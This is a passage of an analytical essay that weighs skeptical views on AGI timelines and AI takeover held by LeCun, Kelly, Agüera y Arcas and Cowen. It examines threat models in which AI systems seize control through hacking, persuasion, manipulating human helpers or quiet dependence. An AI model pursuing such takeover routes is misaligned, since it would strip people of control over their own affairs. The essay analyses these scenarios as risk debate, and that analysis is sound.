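With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. Reducing *e* to 0.001 only postpones the problem, because the chance still falls to about 37% at 1,000 tokens. In 2023 LeCun called such models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes," a phrase quoted in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024). That paper gives his argument some support, because the models it tested were better at predicting the last digit of an arithmetic answer when given the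 correct earlier digits, so early mistakes did lead to later ones.

The formula assumes that every token is equally risky. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most tokens are nearly automatic and only a few involve important decisions. If only ten tokens in a hundred are risky, each with a 1% chance of error, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. In this version, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of hard decisions, but that number grows much more slowly than the number of tokens.

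It also assumes that no mistake can be repaired, which is the bigger weakness. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in language models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model recovered at least some of the time, often with a phrase such as "Wait a minute, let me double-check that." The errors still lowered success rates by an average of 78 percentage points for the smaller models and 42 for most of the larger ones. The exception was R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose success rate did not drop meaningfully.

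*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula for a model that revises its whole answer several times. Call the chance that the answer is right after round *t* *p*ₜ. Let *c* be the chance that a right answer stays right in the next revision, and *r* the chance that a wrong one gets fixed. Then

*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁ × *c* + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁) × *r*

If a model's first answers are right 37% of the time, and each revision keeps 95% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 54% after one revision and 65% after two, and levels off near 86%. LeCun's formula describes the special case in which the repair rate, *r*, is zero, so the chance of success shrinks by the same factor every round.

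Some researchers still defend the older picture. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot itself undo an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. A model cannot delete a token it has produced, but it can write that the step was wrong and redo it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that compounding errors show only how a model can fail to carry out a plan, not how well it learned to plan.

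So the argument gives reason to expect language models to struggle on long tasks where mistakes are hard to notice, but it does not set a general limit on them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, and no process that kept even a tiny share of its errors could have produced it. But Lean could check every line. No comparable tool checks a business plan or a diplomatic strategy, where a mistake may not show for months.

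### JEPA and AMI Labs

LeCun's alternative centers on a world model, a system that predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A machine with a good world model could simulate many sequences of actions and choose one that leads to its goal. It could do this even in a situation it had never encountered, where a system trained to imitate people would have no example to copy.

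He hoped for years that AI could learn such a model by predicting what comes next in videos, as LLMs learn by predicting the next word. It did not work well. There is a finite number of words, so a model can assign a probability to each of them, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible image. Most of what a video shows is also unpredictable. During the interview with Thompson, LeCun could not see the audience. He could guess that most of the seats were taken, but he had no way of guessing what each person looked like or the texture of the carpet. (Thompson told him that they were all dancing.)

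His answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One neural network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers meant to capture what matters in it. A second network, the predictor, works only with those lists. The version for still images, which Litman (2026) explains step by step in *The Annotated JEPA*, hides part of the picture, and the predictor predicts the list for the hidden part from the list for the visible part. Because it doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, the encoder can drop unpredictable details. LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature and ignore the positions of individual molecules.

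The method fails if the encoder gives the same list for every image, because the predictor is then always right without having learned anything. Researchers call this collapse, and long relied on engineering tricks to prevent it. A newer approach requires the lists to be spread evenly in all directions, so they cannot all be the same.

Balestriero (2026) uses this approach in *LeWAM*, a robot control system that proposes actions and uses its world model to judge them. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks that need many steps. This is fast progress, but the system still failed more than half of the long tasks, and planning is one of the things LeCun says LLMs can't do. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero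 also reported in a study posted on October 29 that a small model with the right training forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That counts against relying on size alone, but it is a long way from showing that a JEPA can reach human-level intelligence.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years, and became executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding from investors at $1.03 billion, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes its aim as AI that understands the physical world the way a child or an animal does. LeCun tells people to ignore the heads of AI companies because they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. As the chairman of a competing company, he now has his own interest in emphasizing those products' limits,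 though he was already arguing for world models in a 2022 paper, well before he had a company to promote.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that anyone knows what a world model should contain. 蒋 reports that she thinks the phrase has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that she finds it unclear whether an internal model of physical reality would produce the general intelligence people hope for.

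LeCun's near dates depended on this research working out. He told Manyika that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" have to come first, and his five-year minimum was for being on a good path, by which he means having a method that clearly works. This is why his timeline did not follow those of people who expect LLMs to reach human-level AI. A record score by GPT-6 Astra gave them a reason to expect it sooner, but on his theory it was progress with the wrong kind of system. His date should have depended instead on progress with systems like JEPA, where the 2026 results were encouraging but small.

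### Mathematics and software as exceptions

In May 2026 LeCun told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning." That soon became hard to defend as a general statement. In August, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was how large a network must be before every coloring of its links, with a given number of colors, contains a single-colored triangle. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. On October 6 the company released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimated the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

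Gowers noted that LLMs find proofs of difficult statements as well as counterexamples, and Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, so trying a huge number of cases until one breaks a conjecture seems unlikely to explain most of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who came to understand the "clever new ideas" in these papers could use them to do all sorts of new things, which is hard to reconcile with mere retrieval.

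LeCun replies that these fields are exceptions. Six days after the October release, he said in Seoul that AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He had made a similar exception before the new results, telling Thompson in July 2025 that thinking mostly happens in the head and doesn't need to be written down, "unless you do mathematics, which is a special case, or perhaps coding." Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, likewise names coding and mathematics as the two areas where he believes in language models.

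There are good reasons to treat them separately. Mathematicians and programmers already work in symbols, which suits a machine that produces symbols. Also, as LeCun told Manyika, a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can grade its own attempts and learn from them without waiting for a person. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) thought the October results might be a real step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever" beyond fields where answers can be checked. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method for anyone to tell.

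Still, the exception somewhat weakens LeCun's argument. He had listed reasoning among four abilities that LLMs lack, and he now has to exempt mathematics and programming, two of the fields where people reason hardest. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also a problem for his position. In his September speech he said that intelligence should be measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of them it can learn, which is close to Chollet's definition. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without instructions, and they were neither mathematics nor programming exercises. He could answer that small games with fixed rules are much closer to manipulating symbols than to working in a kitchen, and that answer has some force as long as robots can't clear a table.

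The exception also covers much of the work of building AI. The people designing encoders and predictors at AMI Labs work mostly with mathematics and code. If language models are as good at both as LeCun grants, they could speed up the search for the breakthroughs he is waiting for. That would be a reason for him to expect human-level AI sooner, even if he is right that no language model will ever reach it.

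## Kevin Kelly: many kinds of intelligence, none of them superhuman

Kelly argued in 2017, as LeCun does, that human intelligence is too specialized to count as general. He went further than LeCun, arguing that no AI will have general intelligence either, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that the story of a superhuman AI taking over is a myth.

Kelly's timeline is harder to determine than Chollet's or LeCun's. He gave no date for human-level AI in 2017 and has given none of his own in his main essays and interviews on AI since 2022, so there is no shortened timeline to report. However, his opinion of current systems and his confidence in his own theory did change.

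### The 2017 essay

Kelly's essay came out in the online magazine Backchannel on April 25, 2017, according to his *Articles on the web*, and his blog, The Technium, carries it as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. People at his talks kept asking whether AI would take all their jobs and resources and drive humanity extinct. Kelly found five assumptions behind this fear and answered each with what he called a heresy.

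| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| People will build a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
| Human intelligence can run on silicon | Cost will limit attempts to copy human thinking in another medium |
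| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence has a limit |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Carlsmith's argument for takeover risk doesn't depend on any of these assumptions as Kelly words them. A system could gain control without thinking like a person, improving forever or curing cancer. Kelly doubts that silicon can closely copy human thought, because one computer can imitate any other only if time and memory don't matter. In practice they do, so he thinks a close copy would need something like brain tissue, and having a baby would be cheaper. He may be right, but he also expects silicon minds to be powerful and alien, which does little to ease concerns about takeover.

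Kelly says that temperature, space and speed are all finite, and asks of human intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But a finite limit can be far above human ability. The speed of light, for example, is tens of millions of times that of the best sprinter.

### Many dimensions

Kelly wrote that future AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better." He compares a mind to a symphony with many instruments. People who fear superintelligence, he says, imagine intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and a machine beyond that. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than people in other ways. Calculators and search engines already beat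 people at arithmetic and recall, and nobody calls them superhuman.

He is right that minds with different strengths have no single correct ranking. It doesn't follow that one mind can never be ahead of another. Kelly's own categories in *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), a later post on The Technium, make a convenient example. He names three main ingredients of human-like intelligence: knowledge reasoning (the kind that comes from reading), world sense (a grasp of how physical things behave) and continuous learning (getting better on the job). Suppose a person and a machine have these invented scores out of ten:

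| | Knowledge reasoning | World sense | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Machine | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Whether the person or the machine is smarter depends on how much each ability counts. If all three count equally, the person averages 6.7 and the machine 5. In a kitchen, world sense might count for 70%, continuous learning for 20% and knowledge reasoning for 10%, and the person scores higher, 7.0 to 4.1. For breaking into computer networks, knowledge reasoning might instead count for 70% and world sense for 10%. The machine then scores higher, 7.1 to 5.8, although it is behind on two of the three abilities.

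Now suppose that engineers raise the machine's world sense to 8 and its continuous learning to 9. The machine now leads on every ability, so it has the higher total however the abilities are weighted. We can therefore call it smarter without putting intelligence on a single scale. A lead on every ability would be less likely with three hundred abilities instead of three, but it would still make the machine smarter in the same sense.

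Kelly answers that engineering involves tradeoffs. A Swiss Army knife does several things passably but none very well, and he expects a do-everything mind to lose to specialists in the same way. But tradeoffs are strict only when resources are fixed. In The Technium's *Most Improbable Agent of You*, Kelly says that the brain runs on 25 watts while the biggest AI systems use gigawatts. One gigawatt would power 40 million brains. A machine using that much power could be better than a person at many things at once, even if a specialist using the same amount beat it at each of them.

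In an earlier essay, *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) wrote that people call their intelligence general-purpose because it can solve more kinds of problems than the other minds they have met. That makes generality a matter of degree, so a machine could have more of it than a person does.

The squirrel is an awkward example for Kelly because people decide whether its forest stays standing, however well it remembers its acorns. Some abilities matter much more than others in a contest for control, and a system with a big enough lead in planning and persuasion might win even if it couldn't fold a shirt. A reader argued more generally in Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly*, a forum thread about the essay, that an AI could still be "exceedingly dangerous" even if intelligence had many dimensions, all of them finite, and were only one factor in progress. This is the strongest reply to Kelly because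 it accepts his whole account of intelligence and denies only that people are therefore safe.

The fact that no single machine will do everything does little to rule out a takeover. Kelly notes that machines as a class outdo people at physical feats such as running and lifting, though no one machine beats an average person at everything. A takeover could likewise involve many specialized systems. They would have to cooperate against people, and someone could reasonably doubt that they would, but Kelly doesn't argue this in his essay. He just expects them to work "together with us."

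### Thinkism

Since 2008, Kelly has criticized what he calls "thinkism," the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Even physicists a thousand times smarter, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

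Simulations only partly get around this. A simulation runs faster than the real thing because it leaves something out, and researchers have to check in the real world, at real-world speed, that the missing part didn't matter. A simulation of a body that included every molecule would run slower than a real body.

This is a good argument against expecting a superintelligence to cure cancer in an afternoon, but a weaker one against takeover. Kelly has "no doubt" that AI can speed up science, so the dispute is over how much. Some work needs no slow experiments, including mathematics, where AI has made its most spectacular advances. A hacker can try an attack on a copy of the target's software in seconds, and a persuader finds out during the conversation whether an argument is working. Hacking and persuasion were two of Carlsmith's examples of tasks that confer power, and Kelly's bottleneck constrains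 them much less than medicine.

Kelly's criticism of thinkism matters more if a takeover would require new weapons or factories. Building and testing those would take time, during which people could notice and respond.

Kelly makes the same objection to an intelligence explosion, arguing that inventing a better mind takes data, experiments and trial and error as well as thought. But most AI experiments run on computers, so their speed depends on computing power rather than on how fast cells grow. Researchers disagree about how much the need for computing power would slow AI progress.

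### How his view of AI systems changed

In Voices in AI's *Episode 75*, an interview from the deep-learning years before chatbots, Kelly said that AI had reproduced only one of the mind's many types of cognition, perception. In March 2023, he told the economics blogger Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist* that AI had reproduced two out of perhaps a dozen, perception and pattern matching. He saw no real progress on deductive reasoning, and he called the new chatbots "universal interns" whose work somebody had to check. Mollman (2023), in *Futurist Kevin Kelly says 'there are no A.I. experts today'*, highlighted the same interview's encouraging point that newcomers had plenty of time to make their mark.

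Kelly's next assessment, *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), was more favorable. He wrote it in November 2024 and posted it on The Technium nine months later, saying that it still held up. In it, he said that some AIs were now beginning to think abstractly. He also said that the inventors of LLMs had been trying to build translation software and were astonished when bits of reasoning emerged from it.

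By February 2026 Kelly was writing in The Technium that the book-smartness of LLMs "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans," and that one model could supply a whole country of PhD-level experts. He said there were few robots because LLMs still lacked a reliable world sense, and that LLMs couldn't hold a real job because they didn't learn from their mistakes. He expected the next sudden jump when somebody solved continuous learning.

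By Kelly's own description, this ability covers research, intellectual problems, digital tasks and perhaps new ideas, which make up a large part of the mental work people do. It is therefore much broader than a calculator's, even if he can say that both are superhuman in one dimension. In 2023 he thought that about ten modes of thinking were still missing, and in 2026 he named two, though he allowed that there might be others.

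He has also become less sure of the theory. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, a September 2025 post on The Technium, he predicted that everyone's ideas about intelligence, including his own, would prove "profoundly wrong." He still thought it very probable that intelligence was a compound of many elements, and he had ChatGPT draw up a table of 49 of them. In an August 2026 post, *Without a theory of intelligence*, he asks whether intelligence has one dimension or many and answers, "We don't know that either." He ended the 2017 essay by admitting that he could be wrong, but he also called "smarter than humans" meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. If he doesn't know whether it does, he can't know that the phrase is meaningless.

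### What he has said about dates

Kelly told Smith in 2023 that AI would change society more than electricity and fire, but that its full effects would take "centuries to play out." This forecast is about society and gives little indication of when the machines will arrive. In the November 2024 memo, he again emphasized how slowly society adapts, writing that even if AI stopped improving that day, organizations and individuals would need five to ten years to absorb what they already had.

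"We have time," Kelly added, because AI was not improving exponentially. Each modest gain in reasoning took exponentially more data and computing power. He had also made this argument in 2017, after asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress. Kurzweil replied that AI climbs one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more effort. He was still comfortable with his forecast of 2029 because he thought few levels remained.

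Kelly also insists that nobody has a metric for intelligence, but without one he can't know that intelligence is rising slowly. Narrower measures exist. METR, for example, tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, which doubled nearly five times in twenty months. He could answer that task length is not intelligence, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against his view.

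Kelly came closest to giving a date for AGI in one line of The Technium's *Weekly Links, 07/31/2026* (2026). He recommended a profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose roughly 40-year-old forecast of AGI in 2028 he called "correct". A forecast for 2028 could not have come true by July 2026, so he may have thought that AGI was on schedule. But he may only have been repeating the profile's headline, which said that Moravec had been right about AI. One line recommending an article is not enough evidence to attribute a 2028 timeline to him.

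He is more definite about robots. In September 2026 he wrote on The Technium that he had bet Craig Mod a round of gelato that robots will not beat the best human basketball players by 2040. A person playing basketball uses perhaps 400 watts, while a machine under heavy load uses about 2,000, and robots break when they fall over. The bet is compatible with a short timeline for human-level AI, because human-level AI requires only mental work.

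Kelly still rejects the singularity, the idea that technology will accelerate to a point beyond which nobody can foresee anything. In February 2026 he reposted a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, with a note calling the singularity "an ongoing illusion." If something doubles every year, it grows each year by as much as its entire size the year before, so the curve seems to shoot upward wherever the chart ends, and a chart drawn in 1800 would have shown a singularity in 1800.

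This is a sound objection to predicting a date from the shape of a curve. It doesn't rule out a sudden change, since water heated at a steady rate still boils at a particular moment. A reader of Kelly's newsletter objected that phase transitions are real no matter how the axes are drawn. In what is evidently his own reply, Kelly agreed and admitted that he had mixed up the two ideas. "We could have a phase transition any day now," he wrote, long before any singularity.

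### What he has said about danger

In 2017 Kelly compared a superhuman AI to an asteroid strike. He thought the probability was above zero, so it made sense to support the people who watch for asteroids, but not to plan cities around them. He also shared the wider aim of making AI friendly. The comparison works only if the probability is tiny. Astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact by counting asteroids and craters, but Kelly's estimate depended on a theory of intelligence that he is now much less sure of.

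Kelly's view of how hard it is to give AI good values has changed more than his other views. In 2023 he told Smith that programming ethics into an AI was not difficult, because "it is just more code." The hard part, he said, was that people disagree about what good values are. In August 2026 he wrote that "real alignment" may well require a theory of intelligence, which nobody has, and that developers were proceeding by "unscientific trial and error." He thereby concedes much of step 3 in the takeover argument, that AI systems could end up with goals people don't want.

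He has not become alarmed, though. In the 2024 memo he accused "doomers" of believing the hype and said that policy should respond to actual harms, which so far were "almost nil." In October 2026 he said that he considers "one huge AI in the sky" less likely than a world, fifty years from now, in which countless small AIs surround people like air and no company or government can control the whole system. A major danger would be the system's sudden collapse, and it would also produce scams and hostile agents. People would manage it like a garden, with fences, borders and constant intervention.

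In this future, people depend on AI for almost everything and nobody is in charge of the result, though no machine has seized power. This is close to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control. Kelly's remedy, in a post soon afterwards, is to distribute power by having each person own and train an AI. He would much rather have "a billion AIs running the world" than three or four. That would keep power in human hands only if the owners could reliably control their AIs, and he had written in August that nobody yet knows how to engineer values into them except by trial and error.

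## Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Tyler Cowen: AGI already here, takeover still doubted

Kelly avoids naming a date for human-level AI, but Agüera y Arcas wrote in October 2023 that AGI had arrived, and Cowen wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was AGI. Neither can play down the risk of takeover by saying that AGI is far off. Either they have other good reasons to doubt takeover, or the systems they call AGI are not the kind that the argument for takeover is about.

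Both doubt that AI will take over, but there is little sign that either ever doubted short AGI timelines. Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, recalled in an essay reprinted by The Free Press that he had stressed in several books that most Americans had lived their whole lives without truly radical technological change (Cowen, 2023). That claim was about the past and set no date for AI. Agüera y Arcas gave his views on AGI and on extinction in two essays in 2023 and presented neither as a change of mind.

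Cowen's doubts about takeover go back at least to December 2022. In a talk that month, excerpted in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), he mentioned the fear that AGI "may pulp us into paperclips," a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips uses up the whole world to do it. He was interested in how this fear had become intertwined with charity work against malaria. Stanford's Book Haven blog, in *Tyler Cowen*, quotes him as saying he has "never been convinced" of the danger.

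### General but unreliable

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, compared the chatbots of 2023 to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than any modern computer, but it was the first that people could program for general purposes, and later machines only improved on that ability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that AI had just become general-purpose too. Unlike IBM's Deep Blue, which only played chess, ChatGPT and its rivals could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, images as well as text, and dozens of languages.

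The fifth kind of generality on their list is the ability to take on a new task from instructions alone. Their example is "equiantonyms", a word they invented for pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters, such as *love* and *hate*. A model can look for such pairs even though nobody trained it to.

They admitted that these models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong, and that passing a law exam does not qualify a model to practice law. But they objected to critics who require AGI to work in a particular way, such as by manipulating explicit symbols. They argued that if a system passes a well-made test, it doesn't matter how.

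Marcus (2023), one of the critics they named, answered within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently once thought a summer would be enough to solve computer vision. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing systems that anyone could try, not predicting new ones. They and Marcus disagreed about whether such breadth should be called AGI.

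In the aside that matters most for takeover, they wrote that fixing every flaw in the models would mean building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project." So AGI in their sense can already exist without the systems that people fear. But they did expect AI that could plan and run an online business to arrive soon, and thought it would no longer seem much like a tool such as a screwdriver. They therefore concede most of step 2 in the takeover argument, that some systems will make plans and carry them out.

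They also doubted that superintelligent abilities could appear suddenly, because some apparent jumps come from how researchers score models. A model that must get all five digits of an answer right will succeed only 3% of the time if it gets each digit right half the time. At 90% accuracy per digit it succeeds 59% of the time, and at 99%, 95%. A test that gave credit for single digits would show steady improvement instead of a leap. This is a good point about measurement, but it offers limited comfort because many real tasks are also all or nothing. A five-step break-in to a computer network fails if any step fails, so an AI hacker that improves steadily could go from nearly harmless to dangerous quite fast.

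### How one species destroys another

Three months earlier, Agüera y Arcas had joined three academics in Canada to answer a public statement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

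1. People often suggest that a superintelligence would wipe us out because cleverer species naturally wipe out less clever ones.
2. Cleverness is not what decides it. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.
3. When one species does destroy another, it competes with it for resources, hunts or over-consumes it, or alters its environment.
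4. AI on its own can do none of these today.
5. Before it could, people would have to go through several visible stages, and they could step in at each one.
6. Extinction is therefore very unlikely, though "not an impossibility," and should not be a global priority.

The biology in the second step may well be right, but the argument for takeover depends on AI systems having goals that conflict with ours and the means to prevail, not on cleverer species generally winning. The plants are also an awkward example, because they changed the air just by growing, without any hostility toward animals. People who worry about AI mostly fear something similar, that a system will harm us while pursuing its own goals.

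The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Richards and colleagues wrote that AI does not compete with us for resources, because we supply it with electricity, chips and cables. They argued that a superintelligence would see that it needs us as much as we need oxygen-producing plants, and would try to preserve us. It might find us superfluous only if machines ran everything, including the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. They expected that to take a long time because robotics lags far behind software.

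This argument from AI's dependence on people is the best part of the essay, and LeCun's example of robots that can't clear a dinner table still supports it. But it is an argument against extinction, and a takeover can leave people alive. We depend on plants for oxygen, yet we decide which forests to clear. An AI that needed miners and electricians would have a reason to keep them fed and working for as long as it needed them, but no reason to leave them in charge.

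The checkpoints in the fifth step help only if somebody stops at them. "Data centers do not build themselves," Richards and colleagues wrote, but companies build them to make money, without an AI having to trick anyone. A company that automates a mine or a port has the same motive, and each project looks like ordinary progress. Richards and colleagues considered that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it, and they recommended training and software like those used against phishing emails. Such training reduces the number of victims, but an AI that needed human helpers might need only a few.

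Richards and colleagues also compared the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. An infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is, so this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. But the case for worry doesn't need an infinite loss. Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10% by 2070, and a 10% chance of losing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. Even a 0.1% chance means eight million. Richards and colleagues could reply that the true probability is much lower still, but that reply would depend entirely on their earlier steps, and the comparison to Pascal wouldn't support it. Their other reason for not making extinction a priority is that public attention is limited and present harms need it, which is a claim about what to do first rather than how likely a takeover is.

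Agüera y Arcas has since focused more on what intelligence is. In a 2025 book he argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever material it runs on, and that it is continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. LLMs are therefore "the real thing" and not an imitation, according to the summary that MIT's Poggio Lab published with an interview before his talk there in March 2026. This theory makes it easier to say that AGI has arrived, but it has no obvious bearing on whether AI will take control. His argument on that question still rests on the 2023 essay.

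### Cowen's AGI day

On April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, Cowen wrote on his blog Marginal Revolution, "I think it is AGI, seriously." His test, in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), was to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter you had expected AGI to be. The questions he suggested in a follow-up, *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), included why early works by the painter David Burliuk sell for more than late ones and how Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics, though simple questions could still trip it up. He didn't mind if others declined to call it AGI.

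These questions test the kind of knowledge a well-read person has. The same model scored no more than 3% on Chollet's second set of puzzles, which ordinary people can solve. In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus (2025) called Cowen's argument "half-assed" and complained that Cowen rarely mentions prominent skeptics. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), took a position in between. He called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "jagged AGI," superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to know where to trust them.

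Cowen attached little importance to the date. He wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event," because people will take a long time to learn to use it, and he did not expect it to move share prices much. By July 2026 he had backed away from the term, saying in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, that he was not convinced AGI was well defined and preferred to think of a continuum (Cowen, 2026).

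Cowen still expects AI's effects to come slowly. He told DeepMind that America took 40 years to distribute electricity properly, and that although AI should be quicker, the people he knows at Anthropic who expect everything to change within a year or two are "very, very, very wrong." In another talk that year, he estimated that human bottlenecks would limit the increase in economic growth to about half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%, according to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in May that he expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment.

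Slow adoption would give people more time to notice problems and would delay when they hand important decisions to machines. It would do less to restrain a power-seeking system, which would not have to wait for law firms and hospitals to reorganize.

In the DeepMind talk, Cowen discussed work, meaning and government, but not extinction. He expected AI and governments to compete and clash without ever fully settling who is in charge, and he thought strong AI would probably be good on balance. But he also said that anyone facing a change this big should be "broadly agnostic," and that because things are pretty good now, an agnostic should be worried.

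### Can nobody foresee it?

Cowen's main argument against the fear of extinction is also agnosticism. In his 2023 essay, he pointed out that when fire, the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody foresaw what they would do, good or bad. He argued that when someone describes in detail how AI will kill everyone, the right response is to remember that every specific scenario is unlikely, rather than to argue on those terms. He added that stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories about how a society holds together, so people who keep thinking about the subject talk themselves into pessimism. He still supported AI safety research and had funded some.

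Cowen's warning about storytelling is sensible, but the rest of his argument doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely. If there are a thousand possible futures, each with a 0.1% chance, and AI ends up in control in 300 of them, the chance of a takeover is 30%, even though each future is very unlikely. An agnostic can't know whether the number is 300 or three. In the same essay, Cowen was also confident that the good would considerably outweigh the bad, which is itself a forecast about a radical technology.

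People can also sometimes predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't foresee the moves but can foresee losing. Cowen could answer that this example assumes a contest, and that people and AI may never be in one. That disagreement is about what goals AI systems will have, and the history of printing can't settle it because a printing press has no goals.

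### Models and bets

Cowen has asked people who expect AI doom for two things that economists respect, a formal model and a refereed paper. He asked for the model on the podcast EconTalk, in a challenge to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for many years that AI will kill everyone. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* describes a prediction market that someone then opened on whether Cowen would acknowledge such a model by October 15, 2023. He also asked online for a paper in a leading science journal, with a model showing that the risk is fairly high. According to *Where’s the foom?*, people offered three papers, including Carlsmith's report.

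Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises. An economist might also want equations for how AI systems and institutions react to each other, but Carlsmith's method makes it easier to see which premises people disagree about. His original 5% estimate included a 65% chance that the first premise would come true. For anyone who thinks it already has, the estimate rises to about 8% (5% divided by 65%), unless they also reject some of the later premises. A more elaborate model would still require a guess about how likely AI systems are to develop harmful goals. If Cowen is right that nobody can foresee these things, he has grounds to reject the inputs of any model, including one that showed AI to be safe.

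The second request is for bets. If you expect a catastrophe, Cowen argues, you should short the stock market, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The usual reply is that nobody can spend the winnings after an extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a probability *p* that everyone will die, and that if they don't, some shares will be worth *S* and the same money held as cash will be worth *C*. What he can expect to enjoy is

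(1 − *p*) × *S* from the shares, or (1 − *p*) × *C* from the cash.

The factor (1 − *p*) is the same on both sides, so the better choice depends only on *S* and *C*. He should hold shares if they will do well in the worlds where he survives, whether *p* is 1% or 50%. Shorting makes sense only if prices fall early enough before the end for him to buy the shares back and spend the profit.

People who fear AI generally expect it to be enormously valuable if the world survives. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered Cowen's latest challenge by pointing out that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish investment advice, and that "Buy Nvidia" had paid off well. He found it a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism, but argued that for an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

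Interest rates are a better place to look, because a lender gives up money now in return for money later and wants more if he may not be around to collect. Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, passed on the argument that if the future really held either ruin or a stock market going through the roof, bond rates would "go to the moon." If the ordinary rate is *r*₀ and the chance of extinction in a year is *p*, a lender who thinks this way needs a rate *r* such that

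(1 − *p*) × (1 + *r*) = 1 + *r*₀

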